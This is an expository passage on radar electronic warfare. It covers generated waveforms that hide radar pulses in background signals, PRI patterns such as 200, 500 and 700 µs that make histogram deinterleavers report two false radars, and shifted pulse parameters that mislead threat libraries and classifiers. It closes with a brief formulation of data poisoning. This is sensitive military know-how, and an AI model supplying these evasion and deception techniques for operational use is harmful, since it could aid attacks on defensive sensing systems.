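The radar's range resolution depends on which background it imitates. The generated waveforms occupied an average of 43% of the sampling rate among weak communication signals, but only 6% among strong ones. The SIDLE waveforms averaged 4%. At a sampling rate of 100 MHz, these bandwidths correspond to range resolutions of about 3.5, 25 and 37.5 metres. The radar would lose much of its resolution when the strongest signals around it were narrowband. Ziemann and Metzler suggest adding a loss that controls bandwidth, but leave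 it to future work.

Neither loss requires constant amplitude. The generator's last layer limits each output value to between −2 and 2, but the amplitude can vary within that range, as it does in many of the communication signals. A saturated amplifier would flatten these variations, changing both the pulse's resemblance to the background signals and its ambiguity function. The experiments do not measure the size of this effect because they added the pulses to recordings in software. The waveform work is one of three contributions in Ziemann's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Intelligent Sensing in Hostile Environments*, and the other two concern imaging.

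### A listener who has studied the generator

The paper does test what happens when the detector sees more generated waveforms in training.

| Generated pulses in the detector's training data | Detected, first version | Detected, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 8,800 | 20.8% | 19.5% |
| 88,000 | 74.5% | 70.0% |
| 880,000 | 80.8% | 80.8% |

A tenfold increase in the detector's training data removes most of the concealment. Some benefit remains, because a fifth of the pulses escaped even a detector trained on a hundred times the original data, while the SIDLE waveforms hardly ever escaped. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second produces 88,000 in 88 seconds. But to train on intercepted pulses, the listener must first know which recordings contain them, which is the problem the network is supposed to solve.

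An ELINT organisation could get around this by copying the generator. *Waveform Randomization for Secure ISAC Against Informed Eavesdroppers* (2026) assumes a listener who knows how a protected sensing signal is built but not the secret seed. The listener uses this knowledge to generate labelled examples and trains a convolutional network on them. An ELINT organisation could do the same with a captured radar, or train its own generator by the published method on recordings from the same region. The second approach would work less well if its generator produced a different mix of waveforms from the radar's.

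Fooling a trained critic also does not guarantee that a waveform will evade other detectors, because the critic penalises only the differences it has learned to detect. *Covert Semantic Transmission in ISAC* (2026) takes a stricter approach to a different problem, hiding a message in a sensing signal. It limits the statistical difference between signals with and without the message, which bounds how well any detector can perform. In its simulations, four networks of different types performed close to guessing. The listener already knows that something is transmitting, however, so the result does not show that a radar could hide its presence this way.

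### Many pulses instead of one

Ziemann and Metzler measured detection only for single pulses. A radar usually sends many pulses towards the same target, and a listener can combine them. Suppose the detector has a 19.5% chance of finding each pulse, raises a false alarm 1% of the time, and makes independent errors. The listener examines 20 recordings and reports a radar if the detector responds to enough of them.

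| Rule | Radar detected | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One recording, one response | 19.5% | 1.0% |
| 20 recordings, at least two responses | 92.4% | 1.7% |
| 20 recordings, at least three responses | 77.8% | 0.1% |

Twenty pulses are thus enough to undo most of the concealment. The real gain could be smaller, because a background that hides one pulse well may also hide the next, and because the listener has to know roughly when the pulses will arrive. A regular pulse repetition interval would make their arrival easier to predict.

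Repeating one waveform would make the radar much easier to detect, because the listener could correlate two recordings with each other without knowing the waveform. If each recording contains the same 1,024-sample pulse in independent noise of equal power, the correlation peak is about 18 times the typical random value. The generator can avoid this by producing a new waveform for every pulse, but the radar then needs a new filter each time. The false peaks also change from pulse to pulse, which makes it harder to cancel echoes from the ground.

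Theory from outside radar suggests the problem is general. *Fundamental limits of quantum-secure covert optical sensing* (2017) considers a sensor that probes a target with light while an adversary watches for the probe. The sensor has n modes, which are roughly separate slots for sending light. To stay hidden, it must accept a mean squared error that falls no faster than 1/√n, whereas an ordinary sensor's error can fall as 1/n. The adversary gains evidence from every slot, so the hidden sensor must send less light in each as n grows.

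*Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) finds a similar limit for a sensor trying to detect a change quickly. Covert probing shortens the average delay only by a term of square-root order and does not change how the delay grows overall. A capable listener should therefore eventually detect a radar that keeps sending pulses at constant power. If the listener were uncertain about the normal background, the radar could transmit more before being detected.

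### A different place and a longer range

The generator adapts to the background through the recording y, which it receives along with the random numbers. In the experiments, y always had the same modulation and SNR as the background the critic used for comparison. The test recordings were new but came from the same collection as the training data, so the paper does not show what happens when the radar moves to a region with unfamiliar signals. The radar would also measure the background at its own antenna, while a listener 50 km away might receive different signals, and a convincing imitation of a data link near the radar could stand out there.

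The last difficulty is power. Ziemann and Metzler's test assumes that the pulse reaches the listener exactly as strong as the background. The power a listener receives is

P = P_t · G_t · G_i · λ² / ((4π)² R²),

where P_t is the transmitted power, G_t and G_i are the gains of the radar's and the listener's antennas, λ is the wavelength and R is the distance. Take an invented radar that transmits 1 kilowatt at 6,200 MHz through an antenna with a gain of 1,000. A listener in its beam at 50 km, with an antenna gain of 1, receives about 6 nanowatts. The noise of a typical receiver with a bandwidth of 40 MHz is about 0.5 picowatts, so the pulse is roughly 12,000 times stronger, or 41 dB. Unless other signals in the band are just as strong, the listener will notice the pulse whatever its shape. Reducing the power by a factor of 12,000 would hide it but would also cut the radar's range to about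 a tenth. Listeners outside the beam receive much less, so it is easier to hide from them than from the target.

*Low probability of intercept radar* (1985) judges such radars by comparing the range at which the radar detects a target with the range at which a receiver on that target detects the radar. If both ranges are 20 km, doubling the radar's range to 40 km takes 16 times the power, because the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. That increase in power quadruples the receiver's range to 80 km.

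## Can pulse timing make one radar look like two?

Even if a radar cannot hide its pulses, it can mislead deinterleaving software by changing when it sends them. The software depends heavily on pulse timing, especially when several radars share a bearing and a frequency band. If the software counts the gaps between pulses in a histogram, the radar can spread its intervals so widely that no pattern stands out. The radar can also choose a few intervals whose sums coincide, which may make the software report two radars instead of one.

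Histogram methods are decades old, but they are simple and fast. *Design Technology of RF Stealth Radar Signal* (2024) calls one of them the main sorting algorithm in radar warning receivers and other real-time equipment. Outsiders cannot easily verify which receivers still rely on it or what other checks those receivers run.

### Counting the gaps between pulses

Pulses from one radar are separated by a few intervals and their sums, so the same differences in arrival time recur. Differences between pulses from separate radars are scattered. A histogram of all the differences should therefore have peaks at the radars' periods.

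The eleven pulses sorted by hand earlier give 55 differences. The table shows every value that occurs at least three times. Level 1 compares neighbouring pulses, level 2 compares pulses two places apart, and so on.

| Difference (µs) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 420 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 500 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
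| 720 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two highest totals are for 500 µs, the PRI of the steady radar, and 720 µs, the frame period of the staggered one. Neither value appears at level 1, because pulses from the other radar fall in between. One of the 420 µs intervals is a coincidence, since it separates pulses from different radars. Coincidences matter less in a longer recording, where the real periods keep recurring.

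The software treats each difference that passes a threshold as a candidate PRI and tries the shortest first. It looks for three pulses spaced by the candidate interval, then follows the train as far as it goes. If it finds no train, it drops the candidate. With a threshold of four, the candidates here are 500 and 720 µs. At 500 µs, the software finds the steady radar's five pulses and removes them. At 720 µs, it finds two trains, 300 µs apart, and merges them into one radar with alternating intervals of 300 and 420 µs.

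Counting every pair takes a long time in a real stream, because 1,000 pulses give 499,500 differences. The cumulative difference histogram (CDIF), which Mardia published in 1989, therefore starts at level 1 and adds one level at a time, testing the running total before it adds the next. It also looks for a second peak at twice the candidate interval. The sequential difference histogram (SDIF), which Milojević and Popović published in 1992, tests each level separately and needs less computation. In the example, CDIF has counted all four 500s by level 3, but no single SDIF histogram contains more than two.

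### Spreading the intervals until no peak remains

A radar can defeat the count by using so many different intervals that none of them occurs often. Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Research on the SDIF Failure Principle for RF Stealth Radar Signal Design*, worked out when this defeats SDIF. The SDIF threshold for an interval τ is

T(τ) = a (E − C) exp(−τ / kN),

where E is the number of pulses, C the level and N the number of bins in the histogram. Engineers find the constants a and k by experiment. The threshold falls with τ because long gaps without a pulse are rare in a busy stream.

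Suppose the PRI takes values spread evenly between τ₀ and τ₁, in steps of z. Each value then occurs about Ez/(τ₁ − τ₀) times. Setting this equal to the threshold, and ignoring C because E is much larger, gives a critical interval:

τ* = kN ln[a(τ₁ − τ₀) / z].

SDIF misses every interval shorter than τ*. Because τ* does not depend on the number of pulses, a longer recording does not help. Jia and colleagues conclude that SDIF fails when the range of PRIs is more than 20 times the smallest step.

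Their simulation used 1,000 pulses with PRIs spread evenly from 100 to 200 µs. In steps of 1 µs, each value occurs about ten times, far below the level 1 threshold of between 359 and 536. No interval passed the threshold, and the higher levels showed no usable peak either. The team also tried a radar that cycles through five PRIs, sending ten pulses at each. SDIF sorted that signal without difficulty, so the PRI has to change from pulse to pulse to defeat SDIF, which makes it harder for the radar to measure a target's speed.

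The factor of 20 is not a sharp boundary. With the constants in this simulation, SDIF would miss PRIs of 100 to 200 µs even if the range were only five steps wide. At level 1 it would also miss a plain alternation between 100 and 110 µs, because each interval occurs 500 times, below the thresholds of 536 and 515. The 210 µs frame period would still show up at level 2. A listener could lower the threshold to detect more patterns, but this would also produce more false candidates.

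Jia and colleagues then tested real equipment by feeding the signal through a cable into a reconnaissance system that combines several sorting algorithms. They ran 1,000 trials of 1,000 pulses each, with the PRI varying from 100 to 300 µs. They counted a trial as sorted if the system assigned more than five pulses to the interval it reported. By that standard, the system failed to sort the signal in 83.7% of the trials.

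The PRI range cannot fully explain why the system failed to sort the designed signal, because the system sorted a comparison signal with the same range in every trial. The comparison signal's PRI jittered by up to 50% around 200 µs, which gives a range of 100 to 300 µs. The standard for success is also odd, because a system that recovered six pulses out of 1,000 would pass. The cable apparently carried only one radar's signal, so the trials tested whether the system could find a pattern, not whether it could separate one radar from others.

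Wide variation also has a drawback for the radar. *Analysis of Random Pulse Repetition Interval Radar* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) shows that random PRIs suppress ambiguities in range and speed but raise the general level of false responses around a strong target, which can hide a weak one. In the paper's simulations, a more elaborate reconstruction of the echoes recovered some of the loss.

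When a listener's histogram of pulse intervals goes flat, many pulses remain unsorted, so the listener at least knows that something is wrong. Newer histogram methods use wider, overlapping bins to collect these scattered intervals.

### Three intervals that imitate two radars

If the intervals are chosen more carefully, the software leaves no pulses unsorted. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Radar Signal Deinterleaving Method Against Counterreconnaissance Deception Jamming*, study patterns in which the software finds a false regularity. Zhang Baoqun published a design of this kind in 2016, and Xie and colleagues extended the idea to more types of pattern.

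An invented radar repeats the intervals 200, 500 and 700 µs, giving a frame period of 1,400 µs. Its pulses leave at 0, 200, 700, 1,400, 1,600, 2,100 and 2,800 µs, and so on. The table counts, per frame, the differences between pulse times up to and including the frame period. The third column compares each count with the number that a steady radar would produce if its PRI equalled that difference.

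| Difference (µs) | Times per frame | Share of a steady radar's count | Complete train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 14% | No |
| 500 | 1 | 36% | No |
| 700 | 2 | 100% | Yes, one |
| 900 | 1 | 64% | No |
| 1,200 | 1 | 86% | No |
| 1,400 | 3 | 300% | Yes, three |

With a threshold of 18%, which Xie and colleagues used for CDIF, every difference except 200 µs becomes a candidate. The software tries 500 µs first and finds pulses at 200 and 700 µs but none at 1,200, so it moves on. At 700 µs it finds pulses at 0, 700, 1,400, 2,100 and 2,800. This train never breaks off, because 200 + 500 = 700. The software records a steady radar with a PRI of 700 µs and removes two thirds of the pulses. The rest, at 200, 1,600 and 3,000 µs, form a steady train with a PRI of 1,400 µs. The software records this train as a second radar, so it has now assigned every pulse to a radar that doesn't exist.

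If the last interval were 900 µs instead of 700 µs, the deception would fail. The other two intervals, 200 and 500 µs, would no longer add up to it, and the only complete trains would be three with the new frame period of 1,600 µs. When software finds several trains with the same period, it checks whether they belong together, and it would merge these three into one staggered radar. With the 700 µs interval, it does not run that check because the false trains have different periods.

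The general condition is that the frame splits into two parts of equal length:

p₁ + … + p_k = p_{k+1} + … + p_N,

where p₁ to p_N are the intervals of the frame, counted from any pulse. The pulses at the two boundaries then form a steady train at half the frame period. A pattern needs at least three intervals, because two equal ones are simply a constant PRI.

With four intervals, the software can mistake one radar for a steady radar and a staggered one. This happens with the ratio 5:7:9:11 because 7 + 9 = 11 + 5. If the intervals are 500, 700, 900 and 1,100 µs, the software finds a steady radar with an interval of 1,600 µs, and the leftover pulses look like a staggered radar that alternates between 1,200 and 2,000 µs.

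Radars whose intervals grow steadily or follow a sine wave can also meet the condition. Intervals of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 µs meet it because the first three and the last two each add up to 150 µs. For a sine pattern with an even number of intervals, the designer only needs to choose the right starting phase. The average PRI stays the same, so a radar that already uses such a pattern loses very little. The 200 µs interval in the main example is more restrictive, because echoes from beyond 30 km arrive after the next pulse.

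### Pulses added for the listener

A radar can send extra pulses instead of changing its own PRI. Jia and colleagues list this as one of three ways to resist sorting, along with jitter and carefully designed intervals. Nan and colleagues propose interfering pulses that disturb the sequence of arrival times in *Pulse interference method against PRI sorting* (2019).

If a radar with a PRI of 1,000 µs randomly sends zero, one or two extra pulses in each interval, the 1,000 µs difference between its real pulses is equally likely to fall at level 1, 2 or 3. Each SDIF histogram then contains only a third of these differences, so SDIF may miss them. CDIF adds the levels together and recovers the full count by level 3, although the extra pulses also fill the histogram with accidental differences.

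Extra pulses can produce the earlier deception too. A radar that pulses every 700 µs and adds an extra pulse 200 µs after every second regular one transmits at 0, 200, 700, 1,400, 1,600 and 2,100 µs, the same times as the radar with three intervals. A listener cannot tell from the arrival times alone which pulses, if any, are extra.

Extra pulses take transmitter power and time, and their echoes return to the radar along with the useful ones. The radar could give the extra pulses a different frequency or code to distinguish the echoes, but a different frequency would also let the listener remove those pulses before building a histogram.

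### Finding the frame and checking the clock

Xie and colleagues look for the frame period and ignore any candidate that behaves like a single steady train. Their method first builds a histogram from all levels, with a threshold low enough to tolerate the loss of half the pulses. It then examines the pairs of pulses that produced each candidate.

One measure, the overlap rate, is the total length of all the pairs divided by the length of the recording. At 700 µs, the pairs in the example lie end to end and cover the recording once. At 1,400 µs, three sets of pairs overlap and cover it three times. The other measure, which the paper calls autocorrelation, is the number of pulses that end one pair and begin another, scaled in the same way. It also comes to 1 at 700 µs and 3 at 1,400 µs. The method therefore rejects 700 µs and extracts three trains at 1,400 µs.

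Lost pulses lower both measures. If a share ε of the pulses goes missing at random and the candidate period contains N trains, the formulas in the paper reduce to approximately

overlap = N(1 − ε)², autocorrelation = N(1 − ε)³.

The powers differ because a pair needs two surviving pulses and a shared pulse needs three. The method accepts a candidate if its autocorrelation exceeds 1, or if the overlap exceeds the autocorrelation by more than 0.1774. With 30% of the pulses lost, a frame with two trains has an autocorrelation of only 0.69, but the overlap is 0.29 higher, so the method accepts the candidate. For a single train, the difference is 0.15 and never gets much larger at any rate of loss.

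To keep this rule from excluding ordinary radars with a constant PRI, the method treats a steady 500 µs pulse train as a 1,000 µs frame with two equal intervals. After sorting, it detects that the intervals are equal and reports a constant PRI.

The next step is to decide which trains come from the same radar. If one clock times the pulses at 0 and 200 µs, the gap between the two trains stays close to 200 µs throughout the recording, whereas trains timed by separate clocks drift apart. In the paper's model, random errors change each interval by up to 0.2% of its intended value. With a shared clock, the 200 µs gap then typically varies by about 0.13 µs. Two independent radars with a PRI of 1,400 µs would typically drift about 13 µs relative to each other over 100 pulses.

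The test needs a long enough overlap between the pulse trains. With 20 pulses from each, it mistakes separate radars for one in 0.5% of cases, but with five from each, the error rate is 16.8%. It would also treat two real radars as one if they shared a timing reference.

### What the scores of 0 and 96.5% mean

All the tests of this method are simulated. Xie and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times, with 5% or 20% of the pulses missing in the deception tests and some stray pulses added. All the methods they compared scored above 95% on ordinary versions of the three pattern types. On the deceptive versions, CDIF scored 0%, while the new method scored at least 96.5%.

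SDIF did better than CDIF in a few cases. It scored 76.5% and 98.4% on a pattern of six steadily growing intervals, at the lower and higher rates of loss, but no more than 36.2% on any other pattern. The main example shows how SDIF can avoid the false period. One of the two 700s in each frame falls at level 1 and the other, 200 + 500, at level 2. SDIF doesn't combine counts from different levels, so it may miss the false period and find the true one later. When Xie and colleagues made SDIF more sensitive by lowering its thresholds, it detected the false periods and its score also fell to 0.

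The older methods in this comparison also had the clock test but still failed, which indicates that the protection comes mainly from identifying the frame period, since the clock test compares only trains with the same period. The clock test helps with a different problem, where a steady radar's PRI equals another radar's frame period. The new method scored at least 95.31% in that case.

The percentages are F1 scores that count a pulse as correct only if the software also recovers the right PRI pattern. The software can therefore score 0 without losing pulses or mixing them with another radar's. In the main example, both false trains consist entirely of the right radar's pulses. A more common F1 score, which matches each radar to its best group, would be 0.8 here, because the larger group holds two thirds of the pulses and no wrong ones. An analyst who noticed that both "radars" had the same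 bearing, frequency and pulse width might well recombine them, although two real radars on one ship can also share a bearing.

The method would have a harder task in crowded bands than in these simulations. Its threshold rises with the number of accidental differences, which grows with the square of the pulse rate. By the paper's formula, the main example's frame period would fall below the threshold once the stream exceeded about 20,000 pulses a second, roughly nine times the radar's own rate. A wideband receiver can receive far more, so the listener would first have to separate most radars by bearing and frequency. The tests also don't include a radar designer who knows the new method. Such a designer would look for a false period that contains more than one train, which the rule for recognising frames might accept.

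### Do sorting networks share the weakness?

Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of a learned deinterleaver, either with intervals like these or with timing changes calculated from a network's gradients. The closest radar studies target a different stage of processing. Ma and colleagues, for instance, fooled networks that classify a pulse's waveform. It is therefore unclear whether networks that sort pulses by emitter share the histogram's weakness.

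Neural networks may not be fooled this way, because the deception exploits a fixed procedure that tries short candidates first and removes each train as soon as it finds one. A network does not follow that order. It also learns from correct labels, so if its training data contain patterns like 200, 500 and 700 µs, it can learn that all three pulses belong together. A window of 256 pulses would hold about 85 frames of the example. Two independent radars would seldom stay in step for that long, so a network could learn to treat such consistent timing as evidence of a single clock.

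Whether a network learns this depends on its training data and its inputs. Xiang, Shen and Zhao, in *Deep ToA Mask Based Recursive Radar Pulse Deinterleaving*, describe a network that separates radars using pulse arrival times. This design is probably the most exposed, because it has no bearing or frequency data to show that the two false radars are in the same place. *A Radar Signal Deinterleaving Method Based on Semantic Segmentation with Neural Network* (2021) includes constant and staggered PRIs in its tests, but good results on ordinary stagger are weak evidence of how a network would handle intervals chosen to deceive. CDIF also handled ordinary stagger well in Xie and colleagues' simulations.

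Networks that read the whole PDW have more information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual PRI-Assisted Radar Signal Sorting With a Dual-Path Network*, first divide the pulses into many small clusters with very similar PDWs. A network then uses the PDWs and the time differences within each cluster to decide which clusters to merge. In their simulations, including the time differences improved accuracy by 14%.

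If the example radar kept the same frequency and pulse width, its pulses would probably fall into one cluster, and the network would receive the true intervals. But if the radar sent the 700 µs train on one frequency and the remaining pulses on another, the clusters would match the two false radars. The network would then have to link a steady 700 µs train and a steady 1,400 µs train to the same radar. Wu and colleagues tested complex PRI patterns, missing pulses and unknown radar modes, but none of these is quite the same problem.

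Favoring regular timing could make this problem worse. Agnihotri and Kaur tried selecting among saved versions of their sorting network partly by how evenly spaced the pulses in each group were. Their measure is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by the mean, and lower is better. For the example radar, the correct grouping scores 0.44, while the two false radars each score 0. The measure's influence was limited because it only helped select the network and was not used in the sorting itself. On the public benchmark, the version chosen partly for even spacing found slightly more groups than the version chosen without the measure, 19.9 against 19.4.

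A test of deceptive timing would need a control, because both the network and the histogram method already reported about twice as many radars as there were. Random damage also lowers the network's F1 score, which fell from 0.83 to 0.73 on the simpler streams when the same paper combined lost pulses, false pulses and timing errors at their harshest. The test would have to compare one radar using intervals of 200, 500 and 700 µs, where the first two add up to the third, with the same radar using three similar intervals that do not. It would then count how much more often the network splits the deceptive version into more than one radar.

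## Can altered pulse parameters mislead a threat library?

After deinterleaving software sorts a radar's pulses, the listener compares the pulse train with a library of stored descriptions of known radars. This comparison can give a wrong answer even when the sorting is perfect. If the radar's operator moves one parameter out of the radar's own stored range and into another radar's, the comparison can return the other radar's name. The operator needs only a fair idea of what the library holds, not a surrogate network.

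*Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, calls this kind of identification a "memory game". Operators once measured a few parameters and looked them up in printed tables. Aircraft now carry a mission data file, a threat library prepared for a particular mission. The file can also hold a planned response to each radar, so a wrong match can trigger the wrong countermeasure.

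The library covers more than enemy radars. The US Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), a manual on keeping such libraries current, also calls for data on other countries' forces, US systems and commercial emitters. An operator who wants a radar to pass for a civilian one would try to match a commercial entry.

### Ranges and scores

Suppose a library holds two invented entries whose frequency and width ranges overlap.

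| Entry | Frequency (MHz) | Pulse width (µs) | PRI (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,100–6,350 | 0.8–1.6 | 900–1,100 |
| B | 6,200–6,500 | 1.0–2.0 | 600–750 |

The simplest rule reports every entry whose ranges contain all the measurements. Another rule gives each entry a score for its distance from the measurements:

D = √(Σ ((xᵢ − mᵢ) / hᵢ)²),

where xᵢ is a measured value, mᵢ the middle of the stored range and hᵢ half its width. A low score means a close match. With three parameters, a measurement inside all the ranges can score at most √3, or 1.73, so that is a natural cut-off.

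A radar of type A transmits 1.2 µs pulses at 6,250 MHz, which fit both entries. The result then depends on its PRI.

| PRI measured (µs) | Entries that match | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 700 | B | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 820 | None | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Not measured | A and B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

At a PRI of 700 µs, the library returns one clear match, B, which is wrong. The score makes the error look more convincing because B is well inside the cut-off and A is far outside it. The shorter PRI also reduces the radar's unambiguous range from 150 km to 105 km. At 820 µs, the rule matches neither entry. If the receiver catches too few pulses to measure the PRI, both entries match.

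Widening the ranges would reduce missed radars but increase false matches. If a library had 500 entries, each covering 1% of the parameter combinations in use, an average intercept would fit five entries by chance. Doubling the frequency, pulse width and PRI ranges would make each entry cover eight times as many combinations, raising the average to 40.

Whoever writes the library faces this choice with agile radars. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recognition of Radar Emitters with Agile Waveform* that one set of pulse parameters cannot represent such a radar, so the listener needs several. Fraunhofer (2020), a German research organisation, goes further, arguing in a conference presentation that the traditional database does not suit multifunction radars because they choose their waveforms as they go and no longer have fixed operating modes.

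### The measurement that exposes the error

In the invented case, the antenna's rotation time reveals the false match. Suppose entry A also gives a rotation time of 3.8 to 4.2 seconds and entry B gives 1.8 to 2.4 seconds. The received pulses are strongest each time the beam passes the receiver. The receiver measures 4.0 seconds between these peaks, which rules out entry B.

Entry A doesn't fit either, because its PRI range still excludes 700 µs. Each entry now matches three of the four measurements, so a rule that requires all four returns nothing. An analyst could break the tie by asking which parameter the operator could change more easily. The PRI is much easier to change than the scan of a rotating antenna, so the rotation time is better evidence, and it favours A. But the receiver needs at least two passes of the beam, four seconds apart, to measure the rotation time. An aircraft flying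 at 300 metres per second covers 1.2 km in that time, and its warning receiver may already have displayed "B".

A radar with an electronically steered beam could imitate B's scan as well. The listener would then have to look at the modulation inside the pulse, or at how the radar divides its time among its tasks. Apfeld, Charlish and Ascheid (2020), in *Identification of Radar Emitter Type with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the second idea on an example radar that could manage its tasks in three ways. Their recurrent network could tell the three versions apart, but a library of parameter ranges would not have distinguished them because they used mostly the same emission parameters.

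### Modes kept off the air

A war reserve mode is a way of operating a radar that a military keeps secret until a war or an emergency. A threat library can't identify the mode correctly because nobody has intercepted it and written an entry for it. What the crew sees depends on whether the new parameters match another radar's entry. If type A held back a PRI of 820 µs, its first wartime pulses would match nothing, and the crew would at least know that an unidentified radar was illuminating them. If it held back 700 µs, the crew would see the radar identified as type B with high confidence.

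Programmable hardware makes such modes easier to create. Early radars needed different circuit boards to change waveform, as Vedula and colleagues recount, whereas a software-defined radar can produce a waveform that nobody has recorded, and some can change waveform with every pulse. The mode still has to do the radar's job. Its operators also have fewer chances to practise with it, because every outdoor transmission may reveal it, and once they use it within range of a collector, the collector can start a library entry for it.

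An enemy may learn about a radar mode that has never been transmitted. Besides intercepts, the Department of the Air Force lists imagery, open sources and the examination of foreign equipment among the most common sources for an enemy system's characteristics. Engineers could find such a mode by examining a captured radar. A mission data file can also include anticipated characteristics, so its ranges can extend beyond what the listener has already intercepted.

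### How long the library stays wrong

The US manual divides an update into four processes: detecting a change, determining its impact, reprogramming, and delivering the result to the aircraft. People or software first flag intercepts that differ from the stored data. Analysts then assess whether the difference comes from a true capability or mode of the radar, a measurement error, or a phantom emitter that the deinterleaver created. If the change is real, commanders may respond with new tactics or hardware instead of new data, or do nothing.

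Vedula and colleagues estimated how long each step takes from interviews with the people who do the work. The best case below is an emergency update for a single radar or jammer.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the signal | An hour or less | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Gather and study data on the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
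| Write the new mission data | Within a week | 6 months | Nobody finds the intelligence |
| Load it onto the aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months or never |

They conclude that a non-routine update for one known threat takes weeks or months even when things go well. The manual's target of fielding an urgent change within 72 hours covers only the time after somebody has validated the need for it, and most of the slow work may be over by then. Their estimates date from 2021 and may not describe current performance. The procedure itself has lasted, since *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), a fighter wing's supplement from March of that year, still builds on the 2021 manual.

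A delay of weeks lets the operator of a programmable radar stay ahead by releasing new modes one at a time. With five unused modes, and a listener who needs four weeks to add each one, the operator could stay ahead for twenty weeks. Vedula and colleagues argue that the Air Force would need updates within seconds to minutes to counter advanced radars of this kind. DVIDS, a US military news service, describes Agile Integrated Reprogramming, an effort meant to shorten the process, but the effort's stated aims don't show how much time it saves.

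One proposed remedy is an adaptive system that recognises a partial match and adjusts the stored ranges during flight. It should work for variations that engineers can anticipate, such as those caused by minor damage to the radar's antenna. In the invented case, it would face the same tie between A and B as the analyst. It could extend A's PRI range down to 700 µs or B's rotation time up to 4 seconds, and the second adjustment would make the library match the deceptive signal to B.

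### A classifier leaves no gaps

A threat library returns no match when the measured parameters fall between its entries. An ordinary neural classifier gives every input a known label, because training divides the whole range of possible inputs among those labels. This lets it handle values that nobody stored, but it also labels inputs unlike anything in the training data.

Take a very simple classifier that has learned to separate types A and B by PRI alone. Its boundary lies at 825 µs, halfway between the two stored ranges, and the probability it assigns to B is

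P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp((PRI − 825) / 25)).

The radar in every row of the table is type A.

| PRI (µs) | Library, with frequency and width as before | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A | A, 99.9% |
| 880 | None | A, 90% |
| 820 | None | B, 55% |
| 700 | B | B, 99.3% |
| 300 | None | B, almost 100% |

At 880 µs the classifier does better than the library because it treats a small drift as a small change. At 700 µs both fail. The last row is the most troubling because the classifier's confidence is highest at 300 µs, a value neither type has ever used. This happens because the formula measures distance from the boundary, not from the training examples. The classifier can therefore confidently misidentify a war reserve mode for which the library would have found no match.

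A larger network learns a more complicated boundary but can make the same kind of error. Training on more pulse parameters may help, provided the radar's new mode leaves some of them unchanged.

### Recognising a radar as unknown

Open-set recognition adds the missing answer, "unknown". Fridchay and Kadar (2021), in *Open World Recognition Of Ship Radars*, a student project at the Technion in Israel, applied several such rules to images of ship radar signals. One replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class. The network answers "unknown" if every class falls below its threshold:

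tᵢ = max(0.5, 1 − ασᵢ).

Here σᵢ measures how much the probability varies for known examples of class i, and α sets how strict the rule is. If α is 3 and σᵢ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.7.

Suppose an unfamiliar signal gets raw scores of −6 for type A and −3 for type B. Softmax uses only the difference between the scores and gives B a probability of 95%. Calculated separately, the probabilities are 0.2% for A and 4.7% for B, both far below the 70% threshold, so the network rejects the signal. But if the signal resembles B closely enough to score +4, its separate probability for B is 98%, and the network accepts it. The threshold catches signals that resemble no listed type, which is a different problem from catching a known radar that imitates another.

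Charlish and Apfeld found this difference in an early study of the problem for ELINT, *Recognition of Unknown Radar Emitters With Machine Learning* (2021). They treated a radar's emissions as a language, in which small units combine into larger ones, and compared six approaches in ten scenarios with different sets of known and unknown emitters. Some approaches used a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one, and others used an LSTM.

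An invented example shows how a sequence of symbols can reveal an unknown radar. Suppose a known radar follows a search symbol with another search symbol 90% of the time and with a tracking symbol 10% of the time, and returns from tracking to search half the time. If the first of six symbols is search, the probability that the other five are also search is 59%, while the probability that the six strictly alternate between search and tracking is 0.025%. A radar that alternates for long is therefore probably not the known one, even if it uses the same two waveforms.

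Charlish and Apfeld's methods reliably recognised unknown emitters whose waveforms were also unknown, even when the data were corrupted. Unknown emitters that were more similar to known ones were harder to detect. An operator trying to hide a radar from these methods would therefore do best to use waveforms from a known type, and a reserve mode built from familiar waveforms may attract less attention than a completely new one.

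Later work has extended the idea to other inputs. *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning* (2025) uses the spectrogram of the whole received signal instead of PDWs, so the method also suits radars that do not transmit in pulses. Its network identified 50 emitters with 97% accuracy, but that figure measures only how well it separates the emitters it was trained on. The paper also examines two techniques for detecting emitters that were absent from training. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025), which concerns communication devices, likewise distinguishes detecting unknown emitters from identifying individual ones.

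An "unknown" report is also less useful if such reports are often false. If a receiver intercepts 1,000 known radars and two new ones in a day, and the network wrongly rejects 5% of the known ones, the analyst gets about 52 reports of unknown emitters, 50 of them false. Raising the threshold to catch closer imitations would produce more false reports.

### False signals in the archive

So far the training data and the library have been honest records, if incomplete ones. An attacker could also try to corrupt them in advance, which is called data poisoning. In the usual formulation, the attacker starts from a clean training set D₀ and looks for an altered set D:

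minimise R(D, S), with c(D₀, D) ≤ C.

R is the attacker's loss, which is low when a model trained on D gives the answers the attacker wants on a chosen set of inputs S. The size of the attacker's changes is c, and C is the limit on c.

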